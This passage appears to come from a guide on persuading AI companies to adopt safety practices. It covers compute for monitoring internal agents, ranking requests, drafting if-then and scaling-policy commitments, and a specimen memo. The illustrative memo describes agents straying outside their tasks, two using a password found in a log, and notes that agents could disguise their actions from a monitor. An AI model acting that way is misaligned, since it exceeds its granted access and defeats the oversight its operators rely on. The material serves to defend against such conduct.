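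This leaves them with little computing power (Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3 percent of the company's total). They also can't make anyone else's work harder, because the company will undo any measure that does. A monitoring system can be as complicated as they like for their own team, as long as other engineers hardly notice it.

A commenter who had argued for the 3 percent reasoned that ten people out of a thousand researchers would get about 1 percent if computing were allocated by headcount. But they could probably get more, because some of what they wanted, such as monitoring the company's own use of its models, would be easy to justify for other reasons.

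Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anybody's work harder. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated a large company's systems are and how many constraints their builders work under. He counted even having to pester colleagues for information as disruption. He later allowed one exception, monitoring internal use after the fact, which he thought would bother only a few people, especially if it also produced analysis the company wanted.

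Shah also started from 1 percent of computing but lowered it to 0.3 percent, or perhaps 1 percent for ten unusually capable people. Safety staff usually need less computing than the teams that build models, and the company presumably values their projects less, or it would already have assigned other researchers to them. He didn't think the disagreement mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3 percent.

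For monitoring, though, the team's share of computing matters a lot. If monitoring takes 20 percent as much computing as the use it covers, as OpenAI estimates, a team with 3 percent of the company's computing could watch activity that uses 15 percent of the total. With 0.3 percent, it could watch only 1.5 percent, so it would have to pick the few agents that could do the most damage, perhaps those that can change training code.

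Commenters in the thread accepted that some of the ten would need unusual political skill, and suggested that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Both percentages are informed guesses, since no one in the exchange had measured anything. But the commenter who defended 3 percent and Shah, who defended 0.3 percent, both thought a small team could get monitoring of internal use adopted. That makes it a good first request at a company that cares little about safety.

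OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid for much more monitoring and security than the ten could have asked for. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to the attack on Hugging Face. A company's willingness to pay can therefore change within weeks, so an adviser should reassess it after every serious incident.

It is better to judge how much a company cares about safety by what it has recently paid for and which safety measures it has removed because someone complained. Asking staff is a poor way to find out, since few people want to make their employer look reckless.

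Willingness also depends on what rivals do. Stein-Perlman notes on AI Lab Watch that companies acting together can accept larger sacrifices. A product lead who would refuse a month's delay might accept it if two competitors also delayed.

Some delays are too long for any company to accept. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much time for safety work different levels of political will would allow. Strong international cooperation could provide about ten years, and US government action one to three. A leading company acting alone could use its lead over competitors, which Greenblatt puts at two to nine months. With minimal support inside the company, a small team would get some computing power but hardly any extra time.

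### Whether cheap measures are worth asking for

People who worry about AI disagree over whether to ask companies for measures that are easy to adopt. In the interview, Karnofsky lists 39 projects he would like to see. He thinks companies could easily do many things that would make everyone a lot safer, without losing the race. He compares this to the campaigns that got food companies to pledge to use cage-free eggs.

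Karnofsky's argument depends on his view that several important developers don't believe in the danger or don't mind it. Many people assume instead that every developer would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do. If a careful company adopted measures that left it unable to compete, Karnofsky thinks these developers would be delighted, and would hire its staff and take its investors. He therefore wants measures that a company can adopt without falling behind, and that its competitors might then copy.

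Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that the worst developer may decide the outcome. A terrorist can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and one reckless company with the best model could lose control of it whatever the others do. Karnofsky agreed that this would be largely true if only Anthropic improved. But he expects less danger if the companies with the best models and most of the customers take precautions and the careless ones are some way behind. The careful companies could then use their own AI systems to detect and stop dangerous ones. He compared this to policing, where police have to follow rules that criminals ignore, and criminals still don't bring down civilisation.

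That comparison is weakest for biological weapons, with which a few people might do enormous harm before anyone could respond. Karnofsky treats them as a possible exception that history hasn't yet tested. His argument also depends on the careless companies staying behind, and a cheap safety measure does nothing to ensure that.

He concedes that, as far as he can tell, the risk can't become low unless government policy plays an important role, because companies in a race can't do everything that high assurance would require.

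Critics of easy measures build on that point. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* discusses Google's April 2025 safety plan, which the post's author considers the best from any leading company, and lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold would be only 43 percent. The post also reports that the researchers Barnett and Scher prefer a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them.

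Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in "bumpers", an approach that relies on catching and correcting a misaligned model rather than predicting whether training will work. It writes on its alignment blog that this "largely gives up" on highly confident arguments for safety. Nobody could show beforehand that a company following the approach was safe, even if it turned out to be.

If cheap measures cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent, getting companies to adopt them would be among the most useful things a person could do. But the remaining risk would still be too high, since no aviation regulator would certify an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The new safeguards might also make it easier for a company to tell legislators that the problem was under control.

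The more demanding alternatives have a problem too, because somebody has to agree to them. Safety cases with a more relaxed standard are a possible compromise, but *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Greenblatt's view that their effects on company behaviour are relatively small, especially at less responsible companies.

Laws could bind those companies, and recent American laws provide some evidence for each side. Karnofsky sees modest company measures as prototypes for regulation. State legislators did copy existing company practices, but mostly the milder ones.

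Someone meeting a company next month can't offer it a new law, so affordable measures are the right place to start. But given the critics' case, the list should also include preparations that cost little now and make an expensive precaution possible later, such as designing a data centre so that the company can add stronger security to it. It should also favour practices that still work when other safeguards fail. An adviser should never tell legislators that a company is safe because it agreed to adopt the practices on the list.

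### Ranking the list

Practices that the law already requires, or that the company already follows, come off the list first. An adviser can rank the rest with a simple formula:

value = S × F × ΔP × K

S × F is still the share of risk removed, minus any harm that would only move to another developer. ΔP is how much the request raises the chance of adoption. K is the chance that the practice, once adopted, lasts for the period that matters, say three years. Their product is the share of the risk that the request can be expected to remove.

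To find ΔP, the adviser estimates how likely the company is to adopt the practice if someone asks, then subtracts how likely it is to do so if nobody asks. A popular, cheap practice can score badly. If a request raises the chance of adoption from 85 to 90 percent, ΔP is only 0.05. If the company is undecided about a practice, a request might raise the chance from 30 to 60 percent, which makes ΔP 0.3. An adviser who records only the final chance of adoption will spend a lot of time asking for practices that the company would probably have adopted anyway.

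The safety cost has no term of its own because it already affects both ΔP and K. An expensive practice is harder to get adopted and easier to cut when money is short. Subtracting the cost at the end would count it twice.

Broken promises are the best guide to K. One commenter on Shlegeris's post recalled that OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, 20 percent of the computing power it had obtained to date, spread over four years, and had then withdrawn it. Karnofsky puts adherence to the cage-free pledges at around half, maybe more. He also thinks some of the commitments AI companies have made were never reasonable. For example, some of their security promises guard against a lone terrorist who steals a model's weights, although anyone able to steal and run a frontier model would probably have easier ways to do harm. A company has good reason to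 drop a commitment like that, so whoever designs the request partly controls K.

The following example is for an imaginary company that does none of the three practices yet. All the inputs are invented, and S is a share of that company's own risk.

| Practice | S × F | ΔP | K | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of internal agents | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0072 |
| Outside review of risk reports | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.00525 |
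| Readiness for the strongest security | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.0036 |

By these figures, a request to review internal agents would remove an expected 0.72 percent of the company's risk. Its K is the highest because software and trained staff tend to stay in place. By contrast, managers have to agree to an outside review again for each report, and readiness for the strongest security depends on years of construction that any new budget could cut.

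Readiness comes last because a request would hardly change what the company does. If all three practices were certain to be adopted and to last, it would come first by a wide margin, since it would remove five times as much risk as the review of internal agents. Readiness costs much less than the strongest security, but it makes sense only to a company that can imagine paying for that security one day.

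The gap between the top two practices means little. If ΔP for the outside review were 0.41 instead of 0.3, the two practices would tie, and nobody can estimate a company's reaction that precisely. An adviser could reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as which manager has time for a meeting.

### Which evidence could change the order

Readiness ties with the review of internal agents once its ΔP reaches 0.08, because 0.15 × 0.08 × 0.6 is also 0.0072. Changing either of the other inputs has less chance of closing the gap:

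| Input for readiness | Value used | Value needed to tie with first place |
|---|---|---|
| S × F | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| ΔP | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| K | 0.6 | 1.2, which is impossible |

Even if the company were certain to keep its promise, readiness would score only 0.006. For S × F to close the gap, this one practice would have to remove 30 percent of all the risk at the company, and supporting that claim would take an adviser months. A ΔP of 0.08 means only that, out of a hundred cases where the company would otherwise have done nothing, a request would succeed in eight instead of four. Hardly anyone could tell those two chances apart by intuition, but a few conversations might settle which is more accurate.

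Each percentage point of ΔP also adds more to the value of readiness than to that of the other practices. It adds 0.0009 for readiness and 0.00024 for reviewing internal agents, so the same mistake in ΔP changes the value used to rank readiness by almost four times as much.

An adviser can estimate whether those conversations are worth the time. Suppose the 0.04 is an average of two possibilities. There is a one-in-four chance that the company is fairly open to the idea, with a ΔP of 0.12, and a three-in-four chance that it isn't, with a ΔP of about 0.013. An adviser who can make only one request, and doesn't investigate, will ask for the review of internal agents, which has an expected value of 0.0072. An adviser who investigates first will ask for readiness if the company is open to it, for a value of 0.0108, and otherwise still ask for the review. The average is then 0.0081, an eighth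 more than without investigating. That gain probably justifies a week of phone calls, but not six months of research if the company could have been reviewing its agents in the meantime.

Whoever manages data centre construction can say roughly what the changes would cost, and the head of security will know whether anyone has already asked for them and, if so, why the request failed. If the designs already include most of the features, the company may add the rest without prompting. Adoption is then more likely than the adviser thought, but ΔP is lower.

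A smaller version of a practice should have its own line in the ranking. For example, the adviser could ask only for a survey of which sites now being built could meet the standard. If the survey achieved a tenth of the full benefit, with a ΔP of 0.4 and a K of 0.8, its value would be 0.015 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0048, which is higher than the full request's score. These figures are also invented, but it is probably common for the first step of an expensive practice to score higher than the full programme, because the first step often needs approval from one manager rather than the board.

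The formula treats each request as separate, but requests inside a company affect each other. Shlegeris's ten people have little political capital, and a large request that fails may use up most of it. An adviser who plans several requests should therefore lower ΔP for any that follow a likely refusal, and may do better to start with a practice that scores slightly lower but that the company will probably accept.

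## Writing a practice so that a company can adopt it

Once an adviser has chosen a practice to ask for, someone has to word it so that a manager can approve it and staff can follow it, which is harder than it looks. At Anthropic, people working towards the same published security standard disagreed about what it required. Some thought that even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights. Others thought the standard did not cover theft by such insiders. Karnofsky, who advised the company on the policy, describes the confusion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks the first reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the second even without the upload limits it worked hard on.

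### From a vague promise to a testable one

If a company published the promise "We will test our models responsibly", nobody could show that it had broken it. The table turns that promise into a rule by adding one part at a time. The company in the table is imaginary, and the computing threshold is the one in California's SB 53.

| Part | What two readers could dispute without it | Words to add |
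|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether a few informal questions count as a test | We will run our full biology and cyberattack tests, with refusals switched off, |
| Scope | Whether models for internal use count | on every model that we train with more than 10²⁶ operations, |
| Trigger | Whether a test is in time if staff already use the model | before anyone outside the training and evaluation teams can use it. |
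| Person responsible | Who should have stopped an untested model | The head of evaluations will sign the results and only then open access. |
| Date | Whether the promise has started | This applies to every model that finishes training after 1 March 2027. |
| Evidence | Whether the tests took place | The internal auditor will receive the signed results and the access log within five working days. Every quarter we will publish how many models we tested and how many we missed. |
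| Exceptions | Whether an emergency excuses a breach | In a security emergency, the chief executive may let up to ten named people use an untested model for seven days, and must tell the board's safety committee within 24 hours. |
| Changes | Whether the company can drop the rule on the day it becomes inconvenient | Only the board may change this rule, after 30 days' public notice and with a stated reason. No change applies to a model already in training. |

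The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the whole commitment. The adviser can give it and a few invented cases to two people who didn't write it, and ask each whether the company kept its promise. Suppose the company tests a model, trains it for two more weeks and gives it to staff without testing it again. One reader will probably accept the first test, and the other will object that staff received a different model. The rule therefore needs another sentence about further training. The evaluation team should help write it, because repeating every test after every small update could take up most of the team's time. A short set of tests after each update, with the full set once a month, might be enough.

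Anthropic has published a goal that comes close to this standard. In February 2026 it undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company rewards for finding them. A report would compare the two sets of findings, and Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The deadline and the comparison were clear, but the test of success was weaker because it asked only whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Two readers could disagree about whether one severe jailbreak outweighs ten minor ones, so a stricter draft would have set the scoring in advance.

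### If-then commitments

The rule in the table would let a company run every test, learn that a model can help someone build a weapon, and give the model to staff anyway. An if-then commitment also requires the company to take a specific precaution if the tests find that ability.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky gives the example of a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The "if", which he calls a tripwire, is that a model can advise this person well enough for them to have a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

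The "then" has two parts. The company may offer the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined person from getting such advice, and it must store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, the company would probably have to pause development once it saw warning signs.

Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, since that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Karnofsky describes some substitutes. Novices can attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, as they did in Active Site's trial. Human experts can play the part of the AI over a chat service, which shows where advice helps most. In the cheapest and most common tests, the model answers questions about biology or chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a weapons project,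 so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may not have reached it. He therefore suggests a buffer, with precautions starting when test results indicate the tripwire is near.

People who disagree about the danger can all accept such a rule, because it doesn't require them to agree on a forecast. Someone who expects the capability next year expects strong precautions then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the company to pay only for some tests. This helps an adviser whose proposal needs approval from both a worried research lead and a sceptical product lead.

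The agreement becomes fragile as models approach the tripwire, because sceptics then have to put in place precautions they never expected to need. Some of those who are worried about AI are also dissatisfied with such agreements. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the commitments people would have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, and that companies should act as if they had made those commitments. Whether or not one accepts this argument, it is a good reason to write the tripwire down early, before anyone has a product that depends on where it is set.

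### How scaling policies spread

The best-known if-then commitments are responsible scaling policies, which tie a company's progress to more capable models to its ability to handle them safely. Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which came out on 26 September, asked a company to state:

- which dangerous capabilities would exceed its current protections
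- which protections it needs to contain the danger
- how it will test for early warning signs
- whether it will pause if it can't improve its protections in time
- how others can check that it keeps its word, and how it may change the policy

METR had consulted companies and others before it published. Anthropic had released the first such policy a week earlier, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. The Carnegie paper describes all three as of September 2024.

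| Early policy | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe | "ASL-3" protections: weights that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be able to steal, and strong barriers to misuse; a pause if these aren't ready |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model scores "high" or "critical" in one of four categories of risk | No deployment if the score is above "medium" after safeguards; no further development if it is above "high" |
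| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Security and deployment measures that the company picks case by case; a pause or additional protocols if they aren't ready |

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they chose them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds.

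*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's by March 2026. It also traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice back to these frameworks. But the legislators copied only part of the idea. SB 53, for example, leaves the thresholds and precautions to the company. Karnofsky acknowledges that no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

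The policies were easy to copy because METR offered sample wording for each component and Anthropic provided a complete example. A company could also choose its own thresholds, and even its own name for the policy. The Seoul promise then gave the slower companies a deadline. Signing required little at first, because the expensive precautions applied only to models that nobody had yet built. This was probably the main reason companies signed, but it left the hardest decisions for later.

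### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had to make those decisions in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), in force from 24 February, drops that pledge and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

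Anthropic's own promises are fairly modest. It will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy implied that more capable models would need security strong enough to stop theft by states, which Anthropic now only recommends to the industry. In return, it promises a roadmap of public goals, on which it will grade itself, and a risk report every three to six months that covers some internal models as well as public ones. It must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and has significant redactions.

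Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement. Its thresholds hadn't produced the clear answers it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were out before the studies ended. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. The next set of precautions might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, an American research organisation, describes its own highest standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

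Karnofsky, who led the revision and had pushed for it since February 2025, reports another problem that outsiders could not have seen. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, so he felt enormous pressure to find that no model had. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

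He also credits the old policy with Anthropic's weapons filters, which researchers worked on largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks. Making the filters work took far more than research. Engineers had to build them into the product, someone had to rule on customers' requests for exemptions, and partners selling the models elsewhere had to run the same filters. Busy people in different departments cooperated because the goal was public and leadership backed it. Efforts to prepare for the next level lacked that momentum because the goals were daunting and vague. He concludes that a commitment works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

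Critics accept much of this but still object to what happened. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that this revision took a year of hard work and that he never regarded a voluntary pause as a core goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to act, to try out ideas for regulation and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. His financial stake in the company is a reason to read his defence with some care, though he had publicly described escape clauses as early as 2024.

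The old policy did contain such a clause, in a footnote. Williams and Freund found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was always conditional, but many people who relied on it didn't know that, so an exception this important should appear next to the promise it limits.

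Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think honesty about constraints is better than a pledge the company wouldn't keep, and they value the new reports. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model whose risk is unacceptable, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the added transparency. An adviser could ask today for either of two inexpensive promises that Williams and Freund say Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals: minimum staffing for its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a set capability.

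They also point out that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for a collective solution. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Conditions that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 has an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and it needs the delay to match their safety. Outsiders can't tell when either condition holds, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information too.

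The appendix's third promise is more useful to an adviser. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents is more complete than Anthropic's, by the companies' own accounts. An adviser could cite the promise and ask Anthropic to close the gap. Anthropic might reply that the difference isn't significant, but it would have to give a reason. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still includes an appendix on competitors, and the adviser should quote its current wording.

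A commitment that depends on what rivals do works better if the condition is based on public facts. For example, a company could promise to give outside reviewers 20 working days with each new model once two of four named competitors have published the same promise. Anyone could check whether that had happened, and the first company to sign would risk little.

An escape clause should also state what the company must do when it invokes the clause. METR's 2023 proposal would have required the company to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers that language too dire, and expects that a company invoking such a clause today would alarm nobody. Lawyers might accept a milder duty to publish, within five days, which precaution the company has suspended, why, and when it will review the decision.

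### Thresholds that nobody can measure yet

The text has to specify in advance what the company will do if a test result is unclear. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the policy had required proof of danger, the company might still have been waiting. It is therefore safer to begin a commitment with "unless our tests rule it out" than with "if our tests show".

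This default suits precautions that a company can take without much disruption. If the consequence is a pause that could last years, the same wording recreates the pressure Karnofsky described, and staff will look for ways to rule the danger out. A drafter can require moderate steps, such as more monitoring and fewer people with access, when a result is unclear, and reserve drastic steps for stronger evidence.

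Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's old policy had one for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already listed updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Some revision is sensible in a young field, but outsiders lose track of how close a company is to its limits. A drafter can ask the company to report against both the old and new thresholds for one cycle after any change.

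Before sending a draft, the adviser can ask two questions that Karnofsky's team asked about each goal on the roadmap. Who has to be involved for this to work, and do they think it is doable? In what circumstances would the company regret promising this? The people who would do the work can answer both in a short meeting, and their objections often reveal exceptions the draft is missing. They may also steer the adviser towards something too easy, so the draft should record what they would do even if the company didn't adopt the practice.

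### Templates, and where the text will live

A company is more likely to agree to a practice if its staff can paste the text into an existing policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the European code of practice. METR released it into the public domain, as a Word file as well as a PDF, so a company can edit it without asking permission.

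It pairs risk tiers with precautions. For instance, a model reaches the cyberattack tier if it can solve half of a set of hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities and watch for criminal use. To avoid defining a new measurement for biological weapons, METR presumes that a model has reached that tier if it does about as well on standard biology tests as three named models whose developers had already taken precautions.

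METR warns that the listed precautions may not be sufficient, and it left the measurable tier for harmful manipulation blank. The numbers date from August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so an adviser should keep the structure but ask the company's own evaluators for current figures. For a single practice, one page with the eight parts filled in is enough, and it can be attached to the memo that asks for the decision.

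The adviser also has to specify which document the text will go into. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic keeps that legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. A rule about testing models before staff use them could therefore appear in the Responsible Scaling Policy without becoming enforceable in California. Lawyers will probably accept the rule in that policy first, and the adviser can ask for a date on which the company will decide whether to move it into the legal framework.

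## Presenting the recommendation to the people who decide

Most suggestions that staff send to their managers are never carried out. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How to Sell Your Ideas up the Chain of Command* cites an Accenture study in which companies never implemented nearly three-fourths of the ideas submitted through online suggestion tools, and a hospital that implemented fewer than a quarter of 200 employee ideas. An adviser can expect similar odds for even a carefully worded proposal unless it reaches someone with the power to approve it and a reason to decide now.

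### Finding the decision before writing

The adviser first looks for the person who can approve the practice alone, or with the fewest other people. The adviser can ask any manager, "Could you approve this today, and if not, who else would have to agree?" For a review of what AI agents do inside the company, the right person is often the research lead. The chief executive would probably pass the same request to the research lead, who might resent being bypassed.

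Next, the adviser finds out what that person is already due to decide, and when. Research leads divide up computing power on a schedule, and they often have a say in what agents may do without approval. A proposal for monitoring fits into either decision. But if it arrives after the research lead has shared out the quarter's computing power, approving it means taking machines away from a colleague. The adviser should therefore send the memo at least a week before the decision and, a week or two before sending it, show a draft to anyone who has to agree.

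Those people might include the security manager whose night staff would answer the alerts, the lawyer who will ask about the logs, and the team whose agents the monitor would watch. Before the meeting, the adviser can ask each of them what they would object to and what change would resolve it. Someone who first hears of the idea in the meeting will reasonably ask for more time.

Organisational researchers call this kind of persuasion "issue selling". In a 2001 study by Jane Dutton and colleagues, 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital described their successful and unsuccessful attempts to draw top management's attention to an issue. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* groups their tactics into three kinds. Managers packaged the issue, for instance as a business plan or as part of another goal. They involved colleagues and superiors. They also paid attention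 to process by using formal channels, learning about the issue first and judging when to persist.

All 42 participants worked at one hospital and explained their own successes and failures from memory. Someone whose proposal succeeded may credit a good business plan when the director had already decided to approve it. The study is therefore more useful as a checklist of moves than as proof that any of them works, at a hospital or at an AI company.

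In an earlier study, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers how they judge whether the moment is right to raise an issue. They most often mentioned top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. A serious incident at an AI company can create such a moment, as one did in July 2026, so an adviser should have a memo ready before the next incident.

A high-tech manufacturer is more like an AI company than a hospital is. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* draws on six years of observation, interviews and records at such a manufacturer, where a group of employees wanted designers of new manufacturing processes to consider the environment. The group's approach changed significantly as it built up assets and learned from its earlier attempts. Few people advising AI companies will have six years, but even one successful request gives the adviser results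 and allies to use in the next.

### The decision memo

The memo should fit on one page and open with a decision the reader can approve by replying "yes". The evidence of risk should come from the company's own records where possible, because a manager can't dismiss those as somebody else's problem. The memo should then list the computing, staff and days required, including any demands on other teams, and briefly describe what rivals do. It should also name an owner and a date. A trial that the manager can end is easier to approve than a permanent change.

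The company in the example below is imaginary, as are all the figures about it. The statements about OpenAI and Anthropic are real and come from the companies' own accounts.

> SPECIMEN: ALL COMPANY FIGURES ARE ILLUSTRATIVE
>
> To: Head of research
>
> From: Head of agent infrastructure
>
> Date: 11 January 2027
>
> Decision needed by: 22 January, when you decide whether coding agents may change training code without a person approving each change
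>
> Request: I am asking you to approve an eight-week trial, starting on 1 February, of an automated monitor that reviews everything these agents do and alerts security staff when an agent goes outside its task.
>
> Risk: In December we read a random sample of 400 work sessions by our agents. In six of them (1.5 percent), the agent had gone outside its task and nobody had noticed. Four cases were harmless shortcuts. In the other two, the agent used a password it had found in a log file. We saw no sign that any agent meant harm. We run about 50,000 sessions a week, so there are probably between 300 and 1,600 such cases a week. With the new permission, an agent that went outside its task could alter the code that trains our next model. We promise human oversight of internal agents in our safety framework, but we can't currently show that we provide it.
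>
> Resources and delay: The monitor would use 0.25 percent of the company's computing. Engineers would spend 15 days building it and 20 days tuning it. Security staff who are already on call would spend about two and a half hours a day on alerts. The new permission would start on 1 February instead of 25 January.
>
> Rivals: OpenAI says it monitors all its internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic says it monitors most internal use of its frontier agents. We have no outside confirmation of either claim.
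>
> Test: Security staff will plant 40 harmless violations. I will recommend continuing if the monitor catches at least 32 of them within 30 minutes and alerts take less than three hours of staff time a day.
>
> Stopping the trial: You can switch the monitor off on any day. Agents would then go back to asking a person before each change.
>
> Owner: I will run the trial, with the deputy head of security as my stand-in. The security officer on duty can pause any session without asking, and only the deputy or I can restart it. You will have the results by 5 April. Monitoring will then continue at the same level unless you end it.
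>
> Limits: The monitor may miss an agent that disguises its actions. The trial covers only a quarter of our agent use. If it works, I will ask to cover the rest, which would bring the total to 1 percent of our computing.

The computing figure is based on the assumptions that internal agents use 5 percent of the company's computing, that the trial covers a quarter of that use, and that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing the trial covers, as OpenAI estimates for its own system. Monitoring would therefore use 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent, of the company's computing. The range for weekly cases is wide because the sample is small. With six cases in 400, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.55 to 3.2 percent.

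The alerts go to people who are already on call, and the monitor stays on after the trial unless someone turns it off. Both choices are based on research into why organisations drop practices that work.

### Why good results often go unused

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. In each trial a city tested a letter or an email, such as a simpler notice to drivers with unpaid traffic fines. On average the tested versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from 15 percent. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested version from only 27 percent of the trials.

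The strength of the evidence made little difference to which versions cities kept. They kept 30 percent of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 25 percent of those that appeared to make things worse. They kept 38 percent of the third with the largest effects and 17 percent of the third with the smallest, but that gap could be due to chance.

It mattered far more whether the city had been sending a similar letter before the trial. When it had, it kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67 percent), compared with six of 52 (12 percent) when it had created the letter for the trial. Researchers and staff of such units had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. The gap was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and also appeared among trials within the same city.

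DellaVigna and colleagues attribute most of it to inertia. A letter that cities already send has staff and a routine behind it, so changing the wording is easy. When cities didn't keep a letter they had created for a trial, they sent nothing. The researchers also asked city employees which of seven things would most help get successful versions adopted. Employees ranked decision makers making adoption a priority near the top, and stronger evidence and reminders at the bottom. These rankings are opinions, and staff may be more comfortable blaming their leaders than themselves.

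Conditions in the cities favoured adoption. The departments had wanted to take part, helped to design the letters and cleared political obstacles in advance, and nobody worried that sending a reminder would put them behind a competitor. A practice that takes computing power away from research may have an adoption rate below 27 percent. But AI companies change their software all the time, and a serious incident can suddenly make a practice a priority. Adoption rates at AI companies will differ from those in the cities, but inertia will probably still be an obstacle. An adviser should therefore try to add a practice to something that already happens, such as an on-call rota or a launch checklist, before proposing a new committee. It also helps to agree before a trial starts on what will happen when it ends.

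Evidence can still make a difference when it is new to the person deciding. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities at a convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk about studies in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes, and 37.9 percent of those invited came. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters, and attending the talk raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points.

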